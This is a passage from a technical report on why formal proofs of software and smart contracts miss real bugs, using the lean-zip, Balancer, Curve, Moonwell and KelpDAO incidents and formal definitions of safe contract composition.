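
Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem alone does not rule out two functions that leave the data unchanged, and it does not cover files compressed by other programs.

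kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the proofs and documentation, so that the attacker would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and set a Claude agent to work on the rest. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

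One bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file that incorrectly listed its contents as that large triggered the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, and crashed when it ran out of memory.

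The theorem is still true despite the overflow, because it describes functions as Lean defines them, and a mathematical function cannot run out of reserved memory. The overflow endangered people who ran the compiled program.

Smart contracts run on the software of Ethereum's nodes, not on Lean's runtime, even if their proofs are in Lean. That software has to behave like the formal description of the machine, much as the proofs for 123 libraries depend on models of a processor and of Linux. Testing is the natural way to check that layer, as in Baek's comparison of predicted gas use with 3,748 real withdrawals. The lean-zip result is encouraging overall because all the bugs were in places where the proofs predictably offered no protection.

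### The Balancer V2 theft

The theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025 is a clear example of what can happen when a good proof covers the wrong property. The theorems were neither empty nor false. People, not language models, had written the code and the specification.

Balancer's customers deposit tokens in a pool and receive share tokens in return. In 2022, Certora reviewed the pools that the attackers later robbed. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it proved two properties:

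- The sum of all users' shares never exceeds the recorded total supply of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

The first is close to the token contract's invariant, S = T. Together they rule out shares that come from nowhere, but they do not restrict what happens in a swap between the pool's tokens, and the money was lost through such swaps.

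When a trader asked a pool for an exact amount of a token, the pool calculated the price by first multiplying that amount by the token's exchange rate and rounding the result down to a whole number of units. It should have rounded up, because rounding down made the pool charge for slightly less than it paid out. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, give typical numbers from the attack. The amount was 17 units and the rate about 1.058, so the pool rounded a value of about 17.99 down to 17 and undercharged by more than 5%. In an ordinary trade, of perhaps 17 × 10^18 of these tiny units, the loss would still be less than one unit, which is negligible.

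A simplified example shows how this becomes a profit. Suppose one unit of token B is worth 1.058 units of token A, and a pool charges no fees and trades at exactly this rate except for rounding.

1. A trader buys 17 B. They are worth 17.99 A, but the pool charges 17 A.
2. The trader does this ten times, paying 170 A for 170 B.
3. The trader sells all 170 B at once. They are worth 179.86 A, and the pool rounds this down and pays 179 A.

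The trader has gained 9 A. If the pool had rounded the price of each purchase up to 18 A, the trader would have paid 180 A and lost 1 A. No shares have been created or transferred, so both of Certora's properties hold throughout.

Nine units are worth almost nothing, so the attackers needed a way to profit from the rounding. Balancer let users make many swaps in one batch and settle only the net amounts at the end, and these pools also traded their own shares. The attackers in effect borrowed shares within a batch and swapped them for the pool's other tokens until very little was left. They then repeated a cycle of three swaps. The first reduced a balance to about 18 units, the second took 17 of them at too low a price, and the third restored the balance so the cycle could repeat. Each round reduced the value of the pool's shares, until the attackers could buy back the shares they owed for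 much less than they had received. Trail of Bits puts the losses at more than $100 million across nine blockchains, and Brener and colleagues put them at more than $120 million, including losses from copies of Balancer run by others.

Certora says that either of two further properties would have caught the error:

- Swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the trader started with.
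- No user operation reduces the value of a share.

Both properties fail in the simplified pool. The trader starts with 170 A and ends with 179 A. If the pool began with 1,000 A, 1,000 B and 100 shares, each share was worth 20.58 A before the swaps and 20.49 A afterwards. The second property is easier to use because it already fails at the first purchase. The first has to allow for several swaps, because a rule limited to one purchase of 17 B and one sale of the same 17 B would pass here, since the pool would value them at 17 A both times.

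The right property wasn't obscure, even before the theft. Certora says it routinely proves such properties for other exchanges and lenders. Trail of Bits had also come close to the problem. In October 2021, it reported a rounding issue in a related type of pool, but could not tell whether it was exploitable and recorded the severity as "undetermined". When it reviewed the vulnerable pools in September 2022, the library with the relevant mathematics was outside the agreed scope.

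The programmers had written down the assumption that failed. They wrote in a code comment that the function always rounded down because the effect should be minimal, and in an early version they added that there was no rounding error unless someone replaced the function that supplied the scaling factor. In 2021, Balancer added new types of pool that did replace it, to include exchange rates. Brener and colleagues emphasise that OpenZeppelin's audits covered only the earlier pools, for which the comment was true. If the assumption had been a formal precondition, a tool could have checked it again for every new pool.

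The model was also a problem, because Certora had replaced some of the pool's mathematical functions with simpler versions to make the proofs manageable. Certora acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. The right property may also be too hard to prove for the full code. For version 3 of Balancer, Certora proved that swapping back and forth yields no gain, but only for a simplified pool, because the real calculations were too complex for its prover. It relied on additional tests for cases the prover could not handle.

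### Ways to test a specification

The simplest check is the one Wang and colleagues ran with Verus, which searches for empty specifications. It would catch the `transfer` rule that required an amount greater than the sender's balance, but not a specification that is merely weak. Both of Certora's properties for Balancer would have passed it.

Mutation is a stronger check, in which someone deliberately puts a bug in the code and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover that bug. For the token contract, computing the credit before the debit breaks the proof of S = T, so the specification covers that bug. If `transfer` instead took the sender's address from the caller without checking it, the proof would still succeed, which shows that the specification does not rule out theft. Trail of Bits recommends mutation for finding gaps in test suites, and it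 works equally well for proofs.

Mutation testing might have helped Balancer. Certora's two properties do not depend on which way a swap is rounded, so the proofs should still have passed after a mutation reversed the rounding. The team would have learned that no property covered rounding, but not that the rounding was dangerous. Many mutations are harmless, so someone has to decide which of the undetected ones matter.

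Agarwal and colleagues turned Verus specifications into runnable tests, and their results show why such tests must include wrong answers. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed on 77% of the problems when tested only on whether they accepted valid inputs and correct outputs. This fell to 58% when the tests also checked whether they rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of these added cases came from competitors trying to break each other's programs, and they exposed errors that the official tests missed.

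To find out how much such tests miss, Wang and colleagues weakened 415 postconditions that were known to be correct. Their tests caught 334 of the changes, or 80%. They recommend choosing wrong answers that each break a different guarantee, since an answer that breaks several will still be rejected if the specification is missing one of them. For smart contracts, past attacks are a good source of wrong outcomes. For example, a specification for a new exchange should at least reject the outcome of the Balancer attack.

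Independent specifications can be compared with each other. For the task of finding the smallest number in a list, specifications from five different language models included the same requirement, which the reference lacked. When the researchers added it, 10 of the 11 versions became provably equivalent to the reference. This supports Buterin's advice to express an intention in several ways and check that they agree, although models trained on similar material may well omit the same requirements.

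A person ultimately has to read the specification, and it helps if it is short. But even in a short specification, a missing property is much harder to notice than a wrong one. Balancer's two properties took only two sentences, and nearly anyone who read them would have agreed that they were true and desirable. A reviewer can make missing properties easier to find by asking how someone could still steal money if every listed property held. For Balancer, the answer was to trade with the pool at the wrong price.

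## Why proofs about separate contracts do not cover their interaction

Contracts rely on one another. A lender reads a price feed, an exchange moves tokens that somebody else issued, and a flash-loan pool runs code that the borrower supplies. Even if each contract had a complete proof, someone would still have to show that it behaves as the other contracts' proofs assume.

### What a prover does at a call

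Certora's *Working with Multiple Contracts* uses the example of a pool that accepts deposits of one token, the asset. The rule to check is that a deposit of n raises the pool's asset balance by n. But the asset's own contract stores that balance, and the pool changes it by calling the asset's `transferFrom` function. The prover therefore needs a description of what that function does.

When a prover checks one contract alone, it can assume that outside code does almost anything. Given only a pool's code, the prover lets `transferFrom` change the asset's balances arbitrarily and `balanceOf` return any number. It then reports a failure in which the balance is 3 before the deposit and 9 after it, which doesn't match the amount deposited. A normal token would never behave like this, so the report is a false alarm.

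The user can instead load the asset's code and tell the prover that the pool calls this contract. The rule then passes, but the formula grows, because the prover has to consider every path through the called function at every call. Certora's *Timeouts* gives the example of a rule that calls a function with five paths ten times in a row. This makes 5^10 combinations of paths, or nearly ten million, and the prover times out after two hours. Runtime Verification's *Compositional Symbolic Execution (CSE) and Node Merging* describes the same problem in Kontrol, which can analyse a function once and reuse the result.

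The remaining option is to put a summary in place of the called code. Certora's *The Methods Block* lists several kinds:

| Summary | What the called code may do | What the proof then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| `HAVOC_ALL` | Change any contract and return anything | Nothing about the called code |
| `HAVOC_ECF` | Change any contract except the caller, and return anything | The called code does not call back and change the caller |
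| `NONDET` | Return anything but change nothing | The function only reads data |
| `DISPATCHER(true)` | Act like any suitable contract the user has loaded | No other contract will ever receive the call |

`HAVOC_ALL` is always sound but causes many false alarms because it lets outside code overwrite the caller's storage in ways that no real contract could. By default, the prover uses `NONDET` for functions that only read data and `HAVOC_ECF` for most others, so a passing result under the default settings assumes that no harmful callback occurs. Certora warns that summaries are generally unsound, except for `HAVOC_ALL` and `NONDET` on read-only functions.

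SolCMC does consider callbacks. The Ethereum Foundation (2021), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, gives an example that works like this one:

```solidity
contract Notifier {
    uint total;

    function change(uint newTotal) public { total = newTotal; }

    function notify(Listener other) public {
        uint before = total;
        other.ping();
        assert(total == before);
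    }
}
```

The assertion can fail even though `notify` never changes `total`, because the unknown contract can call `change` before `ping` finishes. The Solidity documentation shows the usual remedy, a lock shared by the contract's functions. With the lock in place, SolCMC can prove that the variable stays the same whatever the outside code does. If the programmer leaves the lock off the function that sets the variable, SolCMC finds the attack automatically.

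A contract may call other contracts that do not exist yet when the proof is made. Certora's pool also offers flash loans, and each borrower supplies a contract for the pool to call. The rule to prove is that a loan never reduces the pool's balance. With a `DISPATCHER` summary and one sample borrower that does nothing, the rule passes, but this shows only that such a borrower is harmless. When Certora adds a borrower that tries to transfer the pool's tokens to itself, the prover finds a violation in which the pool has given that borrower unlimited permission to transfer them. The real pool never gives that permission, and the user can prove this separately to remove the false alarm. Certora also describes a sample borrower that can call any of the pool's functions with any arguments. This borrower makes only one callback, so the check would miss an attack that needs two.

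### Assume-guarantee reasoning

It would be wasteful to analyse every contract together with all the contracts it calls. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits the work by proving each contract under stated assumptions about the others, then proving that the others satisfy them. Take a lender and a price feed:

- The lender guarantees that every new loan has enough collateral, assuming that the feed's prices are within 2% of the market.
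- The feed guarantees prices within 2% of the market, assuming that the people who report prices to it are honest and prompt.

Together, the two proofs show that new loans have enough collateral if the reporters are honest and prompt, but neither proof shows that the reporters are. Certora users can apply this method by proving a property of a difficult function and then using the property as that function's summary.

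The verifier for the programming language Dafny checks a function's preconditions, the assumptions it makes, everywhere the program calls the function, according to Dafny's *Specifications*. The function can rely on them because the verifier has access to every call. But anyone can call a public function on a blockchain, including from contracts written years later, so the function has to check its preconditions as it runs or be safe without them.

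The assumptions can also be circular. Suppose two price feeds copy each other. It is easy to prove that each reports an accurate price if the other does, yet both could report $5 forever while the market price is $2,000. To avoid this circularity, the proof has to use induction over time. For example, if both feeds start with a positive price and each copies a price the other reported earlier, both prices stay positive. The same argument fails for accuracy, because a price that was accurate at the start becomes inaccurate when the market price changes.

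De Moura's hope that verified components will combine into a correct system therefore depends on people finding every assumption behind the proofs and showing that each one holds.

### Curve: an invariant that fails during a call

Curve is an exchange for assets that should have about the same value. One of its pools holds ether and stETH, a token that represents staked ether, which is ether locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. People who fund the pool receive share tokens. The pool's `get_virtual_price` function divides the value of the pool's assets by the number of shares. Because the pool collects trading fees, this value per share should only rise. Lenders used it to price shares as collateral.

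In April 2022, the security company ChainSecurity warned Curve and several lenders that an attacker could inflate the price during part of a transaction. ChainSecurity's *Curve LP Oracle Manipulation* (2022) explains how. The numbers below are simplified by leaving out fees, counting ether and stETH as equal in value, and taking the pool's value to be the sum of its two balances. Curve uses a more complicated formula for the pool's value.

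1. The attacker owns 5,000 of the pool's 6,000 shares and deposits 1,000 of them with a lender as collateral.
2. The attacker asks the pool to redeem the other 4,000 shares, which entitle them to 2,000 ether and 2,000 stETH. The pool destroys these shares.
3. The pool sends the 2,000 ether. The recipient is a contract, so the payment runs the attacker's code.
4. That code asks the lender for a loan, and the lender calls `get_virtual_price` to value the collateral.
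5. The attacker's code finishes, and the pool sends the 2,000 stETH.

| Moment | Ether | stETH | Shares | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redemption | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
| While the attacker's code runs | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| After the redemption | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

Suppose the lender allows loans of up to 80% of the collateral's value. The attacker's 1,000 shares should support a loan of 800 ether, but at the doubled price they support 1,600. After the redemption, the shares are worth 1,000 ether again. The attacker never repays the loan and gains 600 ether.

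Curve had put a lock on every function that changes the pool's data. `get_virtual_price` changes nothing, so it had no lock, and the lender could call it halfway through a redemption. Security researchers call this *read-only reentrancy*. ChainSecurity found no way to use it against Curve itself, only against contracts that relied on the price. An attacker could realistically double the ether–stETH pool's price, which put more than $100 million at risk. (The July 2023 thefts from Curve had a different cause, a compiler error that kept the locks from working.)

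The affected teams secured their contracts before ChainSecurity published the details. But in February 2023, an attacker stole $3.7 million from another lender, dForce, in the same way. CertiK's *Curve Conundrum* classifies the flaw as outside the scope of dForce's audit from two years earlier.

A proof that the share price never falls from one transaction to the next could have been valid for Curve's pool. As Certora uses the term, an invariant has to hold only between calls, so a function may break it while it runs. In the token contract from the start of the report, for example, the balances add up to less than the total supply after `transfer` debits the sender and before it credits the recipient. This is harmless because no outside code runs at that moment, whereas Curve's pool ran outside code partway through an update.

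Trying to verify the pool alone could have exposed the flaw if someone had chosen a stronger property, namely that whenever outside code is running, `get_virtual_price` either fails or returns the same value as before the redemption began. The pool violates this property, and the tool would have found a case like the one in the table. ChainSecurity's recommended design, in which such functions fail while the lock is active, would satisfy it. Verifying the lender would also have helped, because the user would have had to state an assumption about Curve's price. By default, Certora lets a read-only function return any number, so without that assumption it would not have proved that every loan has enough collateral at the true price. A reviewer could then have asked whether the assumption always holds.

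Most lenders repaired the flaw by making their code call the pool's `withdraw_admin_fees` function before reading the price, because that call fails if the lock is active. Even this repair assumed that every pool had the function and that lenders could call it. Silo Finance's *Curve read-only reentrancy in a few sentences* reports that some pools had no function of that name and that others restricted who could call it.

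### Moonwell: a valid number with the wrong meaning

On 15 February 2026, the lending market Moonwell put into effect a proposal that changed how it obtained prices. One of the assets was cbETH, the crypto company Coinbase's token for staked ether. A cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether because it includes accumulated rewards, so the calculation should have been:

price in dollars = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether) ≈ 1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

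The new configuration left out the multiplication by the ether price. Moonwell's contracts therefore valued a cbETH at $1.12.

Nearly every loan with cbETH as collateral now appeared to be unsafe. Automated traders could repay about a dollar of a borrower's debt and take a token worth $2,200, and they took 1,096 of them. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH, which the contracts treated as almost worthless. Rekt's *Moonwell* puts the resulting bad debt, meaning unpaid debt with no collateral to cover it, at $1,779,044.83. Borrowers also lost collateral, and about 181 of them had net losses totaling roughly $2.68 million, according to an article carried by the exchange MEXC.

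Moonwell's risk manager stopped almost all new borrowing of cbETH within four minutes. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that the liquidations still continued because correcting the price feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

The code change named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. The auditor Pashov, whose post ForkLog reproduces, wrote that Claude "wrote vulnerable code", and the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that Pashov later softened his criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the mistake. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy objects to blaming the AI. He says that automated tests should catch such errors whoever writes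 the code, and that Moonwell had no test to check whether the price was sensible.

Claude helped write a change that contained the error and didn't flag it, but Rekt's evidence does not show who left out the multiplication. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but the changes it attributes to Claude are small fixes, including a test that the price is above zero, and do not include the choice of price source. GitHub's AI reviewer and the human reviewers did not stop the error either, and 99.1% of votes cast were in favour of the proposal.

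The test that the price is above zero is a specification, and a price of $1.12 satisfies it. That price would also satisfy the theory of lending protocols described at the start of the report, which requires only that each token has a positive price. A proof could still have shown that Moonwell's lending contract liquidates a loan only when the *reported* price makes the loan unsafe, which was true throughout the incident.

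A proof about the price feed needed a better specification. Let r be the amount of ether per cbETH, e the dollar price of ether and p the reported price. The obvious property is p = r × e, which fails here because 1.12 is not 2,200. But someone who forgets the multiplication in the code may forget it in the specification too, and Solidity's type checker will not notice, because it treats an exchange rate and a dollar price alike as plain integers. It is safer to compare p with an independent price q, for instance from an exchange where people trade cbETH for dollars:

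0.9 × q ≤ p ≤ 1.1 × q

The reported price was 99.9% too low, so even a much looser limit would have caught it. The same kind of check would have helped in November 2025, when a price feed valued one wrsETH, another token based on staked ether, at about 1.65 million ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes how an attacker used that price within 30 seconds. The malfunction came shortly after the Balancer theft, which had disrupted trading in a related token. But the independent price used for such a check can also be wrong or manipulated, and a narrow limit could halt the market during a real crash.

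### KelpDAO: a message about something that never happened

KelpDAO issues rsETH, which is also backed by staked ether. To let people use it on other blockchains, Kelp locks rsETH in a contract on Ethereum, called the adapter, and issues the same number of copies on the other chain. When someone destroys copies there, the adapter releases the same amount of the original. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) states the invariant:

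rsETH locked in the adapter ≥ copies on all other chains

The adapter cannot read another blockchain, so it relies on messages sent through a system called LayerZero and on *verifiers*, outside services that confirm that a message describes a real event on the other chain. Kelp's configuration required only one verifier, which LayerZero ran.

LayerZero says that the attack began on 6 March 2026, when someone tricked one of its developers and stole login credentials. The attackers then took over the servers that supplied the verifier with data from other chains. These servers sent the verifier false data while still giving correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On 18 April, the attackers overloaded an outside provider that the verifier also used, which left the verifier relying entirely on the compromised servers.

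The verifier then approved a message that entitled the attackers to 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, although nobody had destroyed any copies. The other chain, Unichain, had sent only 307 messages, but the adapter accepted one numbered 308. The adapter's balance fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223. LayerZero and several security companies attribute the theft to North Korean hackers.

A proof about the adapter could have shown that it releases tokens only for a message that the required verifiers have approved, only once per message, and only in the amount stated. The adapter did all of this during the theft. The invariant itself depends on another contract and on people, so the most anyone could have proved is that the adapter always holds enough rsETH if every approved message corresponds to a real destruction of copies. In the theft, an approved message did not correspond to a real destruction,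 so this result, though still true, did not guarantee that the adapter would hold enough rsETH.

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a formal model should have included the verifier as a component that could be compromised. The company sells this kind of modelling, but its argument is convincing. If the model lets the verifier approve any message, a tool will immediately find that a single message can empty the adapter. Requiring a second verifier would then be an obvious improvement, provided the two rely on different servers for their information.

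A proof could also have guaranteed that the adapter enforced a rate limit. This is a property of one contract, and it holds even if every verifier is dishonest. With a limit of 5,000 rsETH a day, the first day's loss would have been at most 5,000 rsETH instead of 116,500.

The companies disagree about who was responsible. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp's use of a single verifier. Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default configuration, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). OpenZeppelin also describes a single verifier as a common default, though LayerZero's guidance recommended several. LayerZero now refuses to be an application's only verifier.

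The damage spread because other contracts accepted rsETH as collateral. The attackers deposited 89,567 rsETH in the lending market Aave and borrowed about $193 million, almost all of it in wrapped ether. Aave's contracts were not at fault. A proof that they enforce the borrowing limit at the price reported by the price feed would have remained valid, but it would have had to assume that rsETH was worth that price.

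The attackers had taken genuine rsETH, and the copies on other chains had lost most of their backing. The value of rsETH now depended on how Kelp distributed the loss. If Kelp spread it over all holders, each rsETH would lose about 15% of its value. Some users had borrowed up to 95% of the value of their collateral. A $95 loan against $100 of rsETH would then have only $85 of collateral, a shortfall of at least $10. Aave estimated its total bad debt in this case at $124 million. If only the copies lost value, they would keep about 26% of it, and the bad debt would be $230 million.

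People who had never held rsETH were affected too. Borrowers had taken almost all the wrapped ether in Aave's markets on five blockchains, so these markets had practically nothing left to pay depositors. Aave later reduced its estimates to $62 million and $163 million, assuming the return of money that the governing council of another blockchain, Arbitrum, had frozen. Digital Money Box's *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* reports that Kelp eventually restored more than 116,000 rsETH to the adapter and that Aave's markets returned to normal.

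### Upgrades and contracts deployed later

A proof applies to particular code with particular settings, and either can change. Many contracts are upgradeable, which usually means that users call a fixed address that forwards each call to code stored elsewhere. The owner can replace that code, and the old proof does not cover the replacement. The proofs of other contracts may also stop applying. If a proof of Certora's example pool included the asset's code and the issuer then upgraded the asset, the proof would no longer describe what happens when someone makes a deposit, even though nobody had changed the pool.

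A proof can stop applying when settings change, even if the code does not. According to Whale Alert's *LayerZero report* (2026), LayerZero says that Kelp originally required two verifiers but reduced this to one before the theft. A proof about the adapter that assumed two verifiers would no longer have applied after that change. Sometimes people break an assumption deliberately and for good reason. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* reports that Aave's governance voted to alter the rsETH price temporarily to liquidate the attackers' loans. While that change was in force, a proof that assumed market prices would not have applied.

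A proof that considers only a list of known contracts must be repeated whenever someone deploys another contract that could receive the call. A proof that allows outside code to do anything already covers the new contract, which is a good reason to accept the false alarms. But such a proof protects only the contract it is about, not other contracts that read its values. Curve's developers could not have listed every lender that would later read their pool's price, and a lender deployed tomorrow may rely on some other value that is correct only between calls.

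Developers can rerun their proofs before each upgrade of their own contracts, and a mandatory delay before the upgrade gives outsiders time to check the result. Developers also need to watch for changes to the contracts they depend on, because the owners of those contracts may not know that anyone's proof relies on the current code. Nobody can rerun a proof against contracts that do not exist yet, so a formal criterion for safe composition has to cover any contract an attacker might deploy later.

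## Formal definitions of safe composition

Qian and colleagues noted in 2023 that most tools for finding flaws in smart contracts analyze one contract at a time. Proving that several contracts are safe together first requires a definition of "safe together", which is harder to write than a rule about one token's balances. Some researchers list the properties that a particular group of contracts should have and check each one. Others have looked for a general test for any contract that a developer wants to add to a blockchain, based on how much money an attacker can take.

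### Checking a particular pair

*Formal Analysis of Composable DeFi Protocols* (Tolmach, Li and colleagues, 2021) models two services that already depended on each other, the exchange Curve and the lender Compound. One Curve pool lets people trade two dollar-pegged tokens, USDC and DAI. The pool deposits the tokens with Compound and holds Compound's receipts, so people who fund the pool also depend on Compound's ability to pay.

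The model uses a *process algebra*, a notation for systems in which several things happen at once. Each contract function is a process that nothing can interrupt, as on a blockchain. A user is a series of these processes, such as a deposit followed by a withdrawal. The model runs a Curve depositor, a Curve trader, a Compound depositor, a Compound borrower and a block counter in parallel, and a model checker searches every possible order of their steps.

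| Property | Result | States explored |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's balances sum to its total supply | Holds | 127,337 |
| A positive deposit never yields zero pool tokens | Holds | 127,367 |
| The exchange rate of Compound's receipts never falls | Holds | 127,337 |
| A Compound depositor never makes a loss | Fails | 430 |
| A Curve depositor never loses more than 20% | Fails | 177 |

The fourth property fails when a borrower takes all the money in Compound's pool, which leaves nothing to repay the depositor. Curve's depositors then can't get all their money back, even if they have never used Compound. The researchers reproduced the failures on a local Ethereum network, but they had left out Compound's collateral requirement, so the pool was easier to empty than it would be in reality.

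Each of the three successful checks took between four and five minutes, but the model had only one user of each kind. Tolmach and colleagues report that the number of states grows exponentially as they add users and protocols. The model also leaves out attackers who deploy new contracts.

### Limiting the attacker's total gain

Whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides which pending transactions to include and in what order, and can add their own. *Maximal extractable value* (MEV) is the most an attacker can gain from these powers. Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, used it to give the first general definition of safe composition. Let S be the current state of the blockchain and S + D the state after someone adds a contract D. Then D is *ε-composable* with S if

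MEV(S + D) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(S)

With ε = 0, the new contract must not increase the attacker's best possible gain. With ε = 0.1, it may increase that gain by up to 10%.

Suppose S contains only an automated market maker with 10 ether and $20,000. Its price is $2,000 per ether, the same as everywhere else, so nobody can profit by trading with it and MEV(S) = 0. A developer adds a bet contract that holds $10,000 and pays it to the holder of the bet if the market maker's price reaches $4,000. This example ignores fees and assumes that taking the bet costs nothing.

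To win, the attacker has to push the price up. The product of the reserves stays at 10 × 20,000 = 200,000. At a price of $4,000, the dollar reserve is 4,000 times the ether reserve, so its square is 4,000 × 200,000 = 800 million and the reserve is $28,284.27. The attacker therefore needs to pay in $8,284.27, or $8,285 in round figures:

1. The attacker takes the bet and borrows $8,285 with a flash loan.
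2. The attacker buys 2.929 ether from the market maker, which now holds 7.071 ether and $28,285. Its price is just over $4,000.
3. The attacker claims $10,000 from the bet contract.
4. The attacker sells the 2.929 ether back for $8,285 and repays the loan.

The market maker ends where it started, and the attacker has gained $10,000. So MEV(S + D) = 10,000, and the definition requires 10,000 ≤ (1 + ε) × 0. No value of ε makes this true, so the test correctly rejects the bet contract.

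Babel and colleagues analyse a similar bet and point out that whether it is safe to add depends on the state. Adding it is harmless if the attacker's money and the pending transactions are together too small to move the price far enough. They don't think developers should rely on this, because flash loans make capital easy to get. They also found that contracts that depend on each other rarely meet the definition. Even two copies of the same market maker don't meet it if their prices differ, because a trader can buy from one and sell to the other.

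### What Clockwork Finance found

Babel and colleagues also built a tool with K, the framework behind KEVM. They modelled two versions of the exchange Uniswap, its competitor SushiSwap, and MakerDAO, which issues a dollar-pegged token against collateral. To keep the models small, they left out the conditions under which a call reverts. The tool can therefore produce attacks that would fail in practice, so it replays each one against the real blockchain state to filter these out.

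One experiment measured how much the order of trades matters by comparing, in sampled blocks, the best and worst orderings for a trader who colludes with the block's producer. The tool tried every ordering for blocks with up to nine trades and 400,000 random orderings for larger blocks, since even ten trades have 3.6 million possible orderings. Extrapolating from the sample gave an estimate of about $56 million of extractable value a month across the three exchanges in early 2021.

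To test composition, the researchers changed the MakerDAO model to take its prices from Uniswap, which the real MakerDAO did not do. An attacker could then reorder trades to depress the price of someone's collateral and liquidate the loan. The attack was worth a total of $542,827 in the blocks with the largest liquidations. In another test, someone had earned 76 ether from a trade between two exchanges, and the tool found that 123 ether had been available.

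The tool can also return a formula. In one example, people vote with the tokens they hold at that moment, and a separate contract pays out if the vote passes. The tool found that, with y tokens in favour and z against, an attacker can pass the vote with a flash loan whenever the lender has more than z − y tokens.

The tool can prove upper limits on MEV, but only for the contracts and transactions its user supplies. The user lists the pending transactions and gives templates for those the attacker may add. In the tool's model, the attacker cannot deploy a new contract, although the definition allows this, so a proved limit could be too low for an attacker who does.

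### Objections to a limit on total gain

In June 2026, Bartoletti and colleagues published a framework that starts from the weaknesses of ε-composability. One of their examples is an *airdrop*, a contract that gives its tokens to anyone who asks. Suppose it holds $100 and MEV(S) is zero. Adding the airdrop raises MEV to $100, so it is not ε-composable for any ε, even though it interacts with no other contract and does what its developer wanted.

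The test can also pass a contract that loses everything. In the bet example, suppose attackers could already take $1 million from unrelated contracts on the same blockchain. Adding the bet raises the total to $1,010,000, an increase of 1%, so the bet is ε-composable with ε = 0.01. Setting ε to zero doesn't solve the problem, because if an attacker can rob either an old contract or the new one, but not both, adding the new one need not change the total.

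Another objection is that the test is hard to use in practice. MEV(S) covers the entire blockchain, which makes it very hard to calculate, and a failure may come from a contract that the developer doesn't control. For example, a new exchange might sell tokens at a fair price to someone who then uses them to exploit an older, mispriced exchange. The new exchange would fail the test even though it loses nothing.

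The last case also shows why a global measure can be useful. Deploying the new exchange causes the older exchange's customers to lose money, and a test that considers only the new contract's losses misses this. But a developer deciding whether to deploy a contract mostly needs to know whether that contract will be robbed.

### MEV non-interference

Bartoletti and colleagues first proposed defining safe composition through *non-interference*, a concept from computer security, in *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (2023). Since the 1980s, researchers have used the term to mean that a system's secret inputs have no effect on its public outputs, so nobody can learn the secrets by watching the outputs. In the contract version, the attacker's dealings with other contracts correspond to the secret inputs, and the new contract's loss to the public output.

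The definition needs a *local MEV*, the most that a chosen set of victim contracts can lose. For a new contract D, compare two amounts:

- L(all) is the most D can lose if the attacker may call any contract.
- L(D) is the most D can lose if the attacker may call only D. D can still call other contracts itself.

S is *MEV non-interfering* with D if L(all) = L(D), meaning that access to the other contracts doesn't help the attacker hurt D. L(all) is never less than L(D), because the attacker can always choose to call only D.

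For the bet contract, L(all) is $10,000. If the attacker may call only the bet contract, the price stays at $2,000 and L(D) is zero, so the composition is insecure. It remains insecure no matter how much value attackers can take elsewhere. For the airdrop, both amounts are $100, so it passes. If ether really rises to $4,000 and someone wins the bet honestly, the two amounts are also equal, whereas ε-composability would count the winnings as extracted value.

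Local MEV measures the victim's loss rather than the attacker's gain. Suppose the market maker is a thousand times larger, with 10,000 ether and $20 million, and charges 0.3% per trade. Doubling its price takes about $8.3 million, and the two trades cost about $50,000 in fees. An attacker would lose about $40,000 overall to win the $10,000 bet, so the bet is ε-composable even with ε = 0. But someone willing to take that loss to hurt the contract's owner could still empty the contract, so non-interference fails.

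The result can also depend on the attacker's wealth. In the *bounded* version, the attacker has only the tokens in her wallet. Someone with $8,000 and no loan can't move the smaller market maker's price to $4,000, so both amounts are zero and the bet contract counts as secure against her. The *unbounded* version takes the worst case over all possible wallets. Because of flash loans, the unbounded version is usually the better choice for a contract that anyone can call.

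*A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (Priyadarshini and Bartoletti, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a score from 0 to 1, which measures the extra loss as a share of the contract's wealth. The bet contract scores 1 because an attacker who manipulates the market maker can take everything the contract has. A developer learns more from this score than from a failed test, but useful limits on the score are harder to prove.

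### Conditions that are easier to check

Calculating L(all) directly means considering every sequence of calls an attacker could make. Bartoletti and colleagues prove that, against an attacker with unlimited money, any one of these conditions is enough for non-interference:

- D cannot lose anything, for instance because it never holds money between transactions.
- D does not rely on any of the existing contracts.
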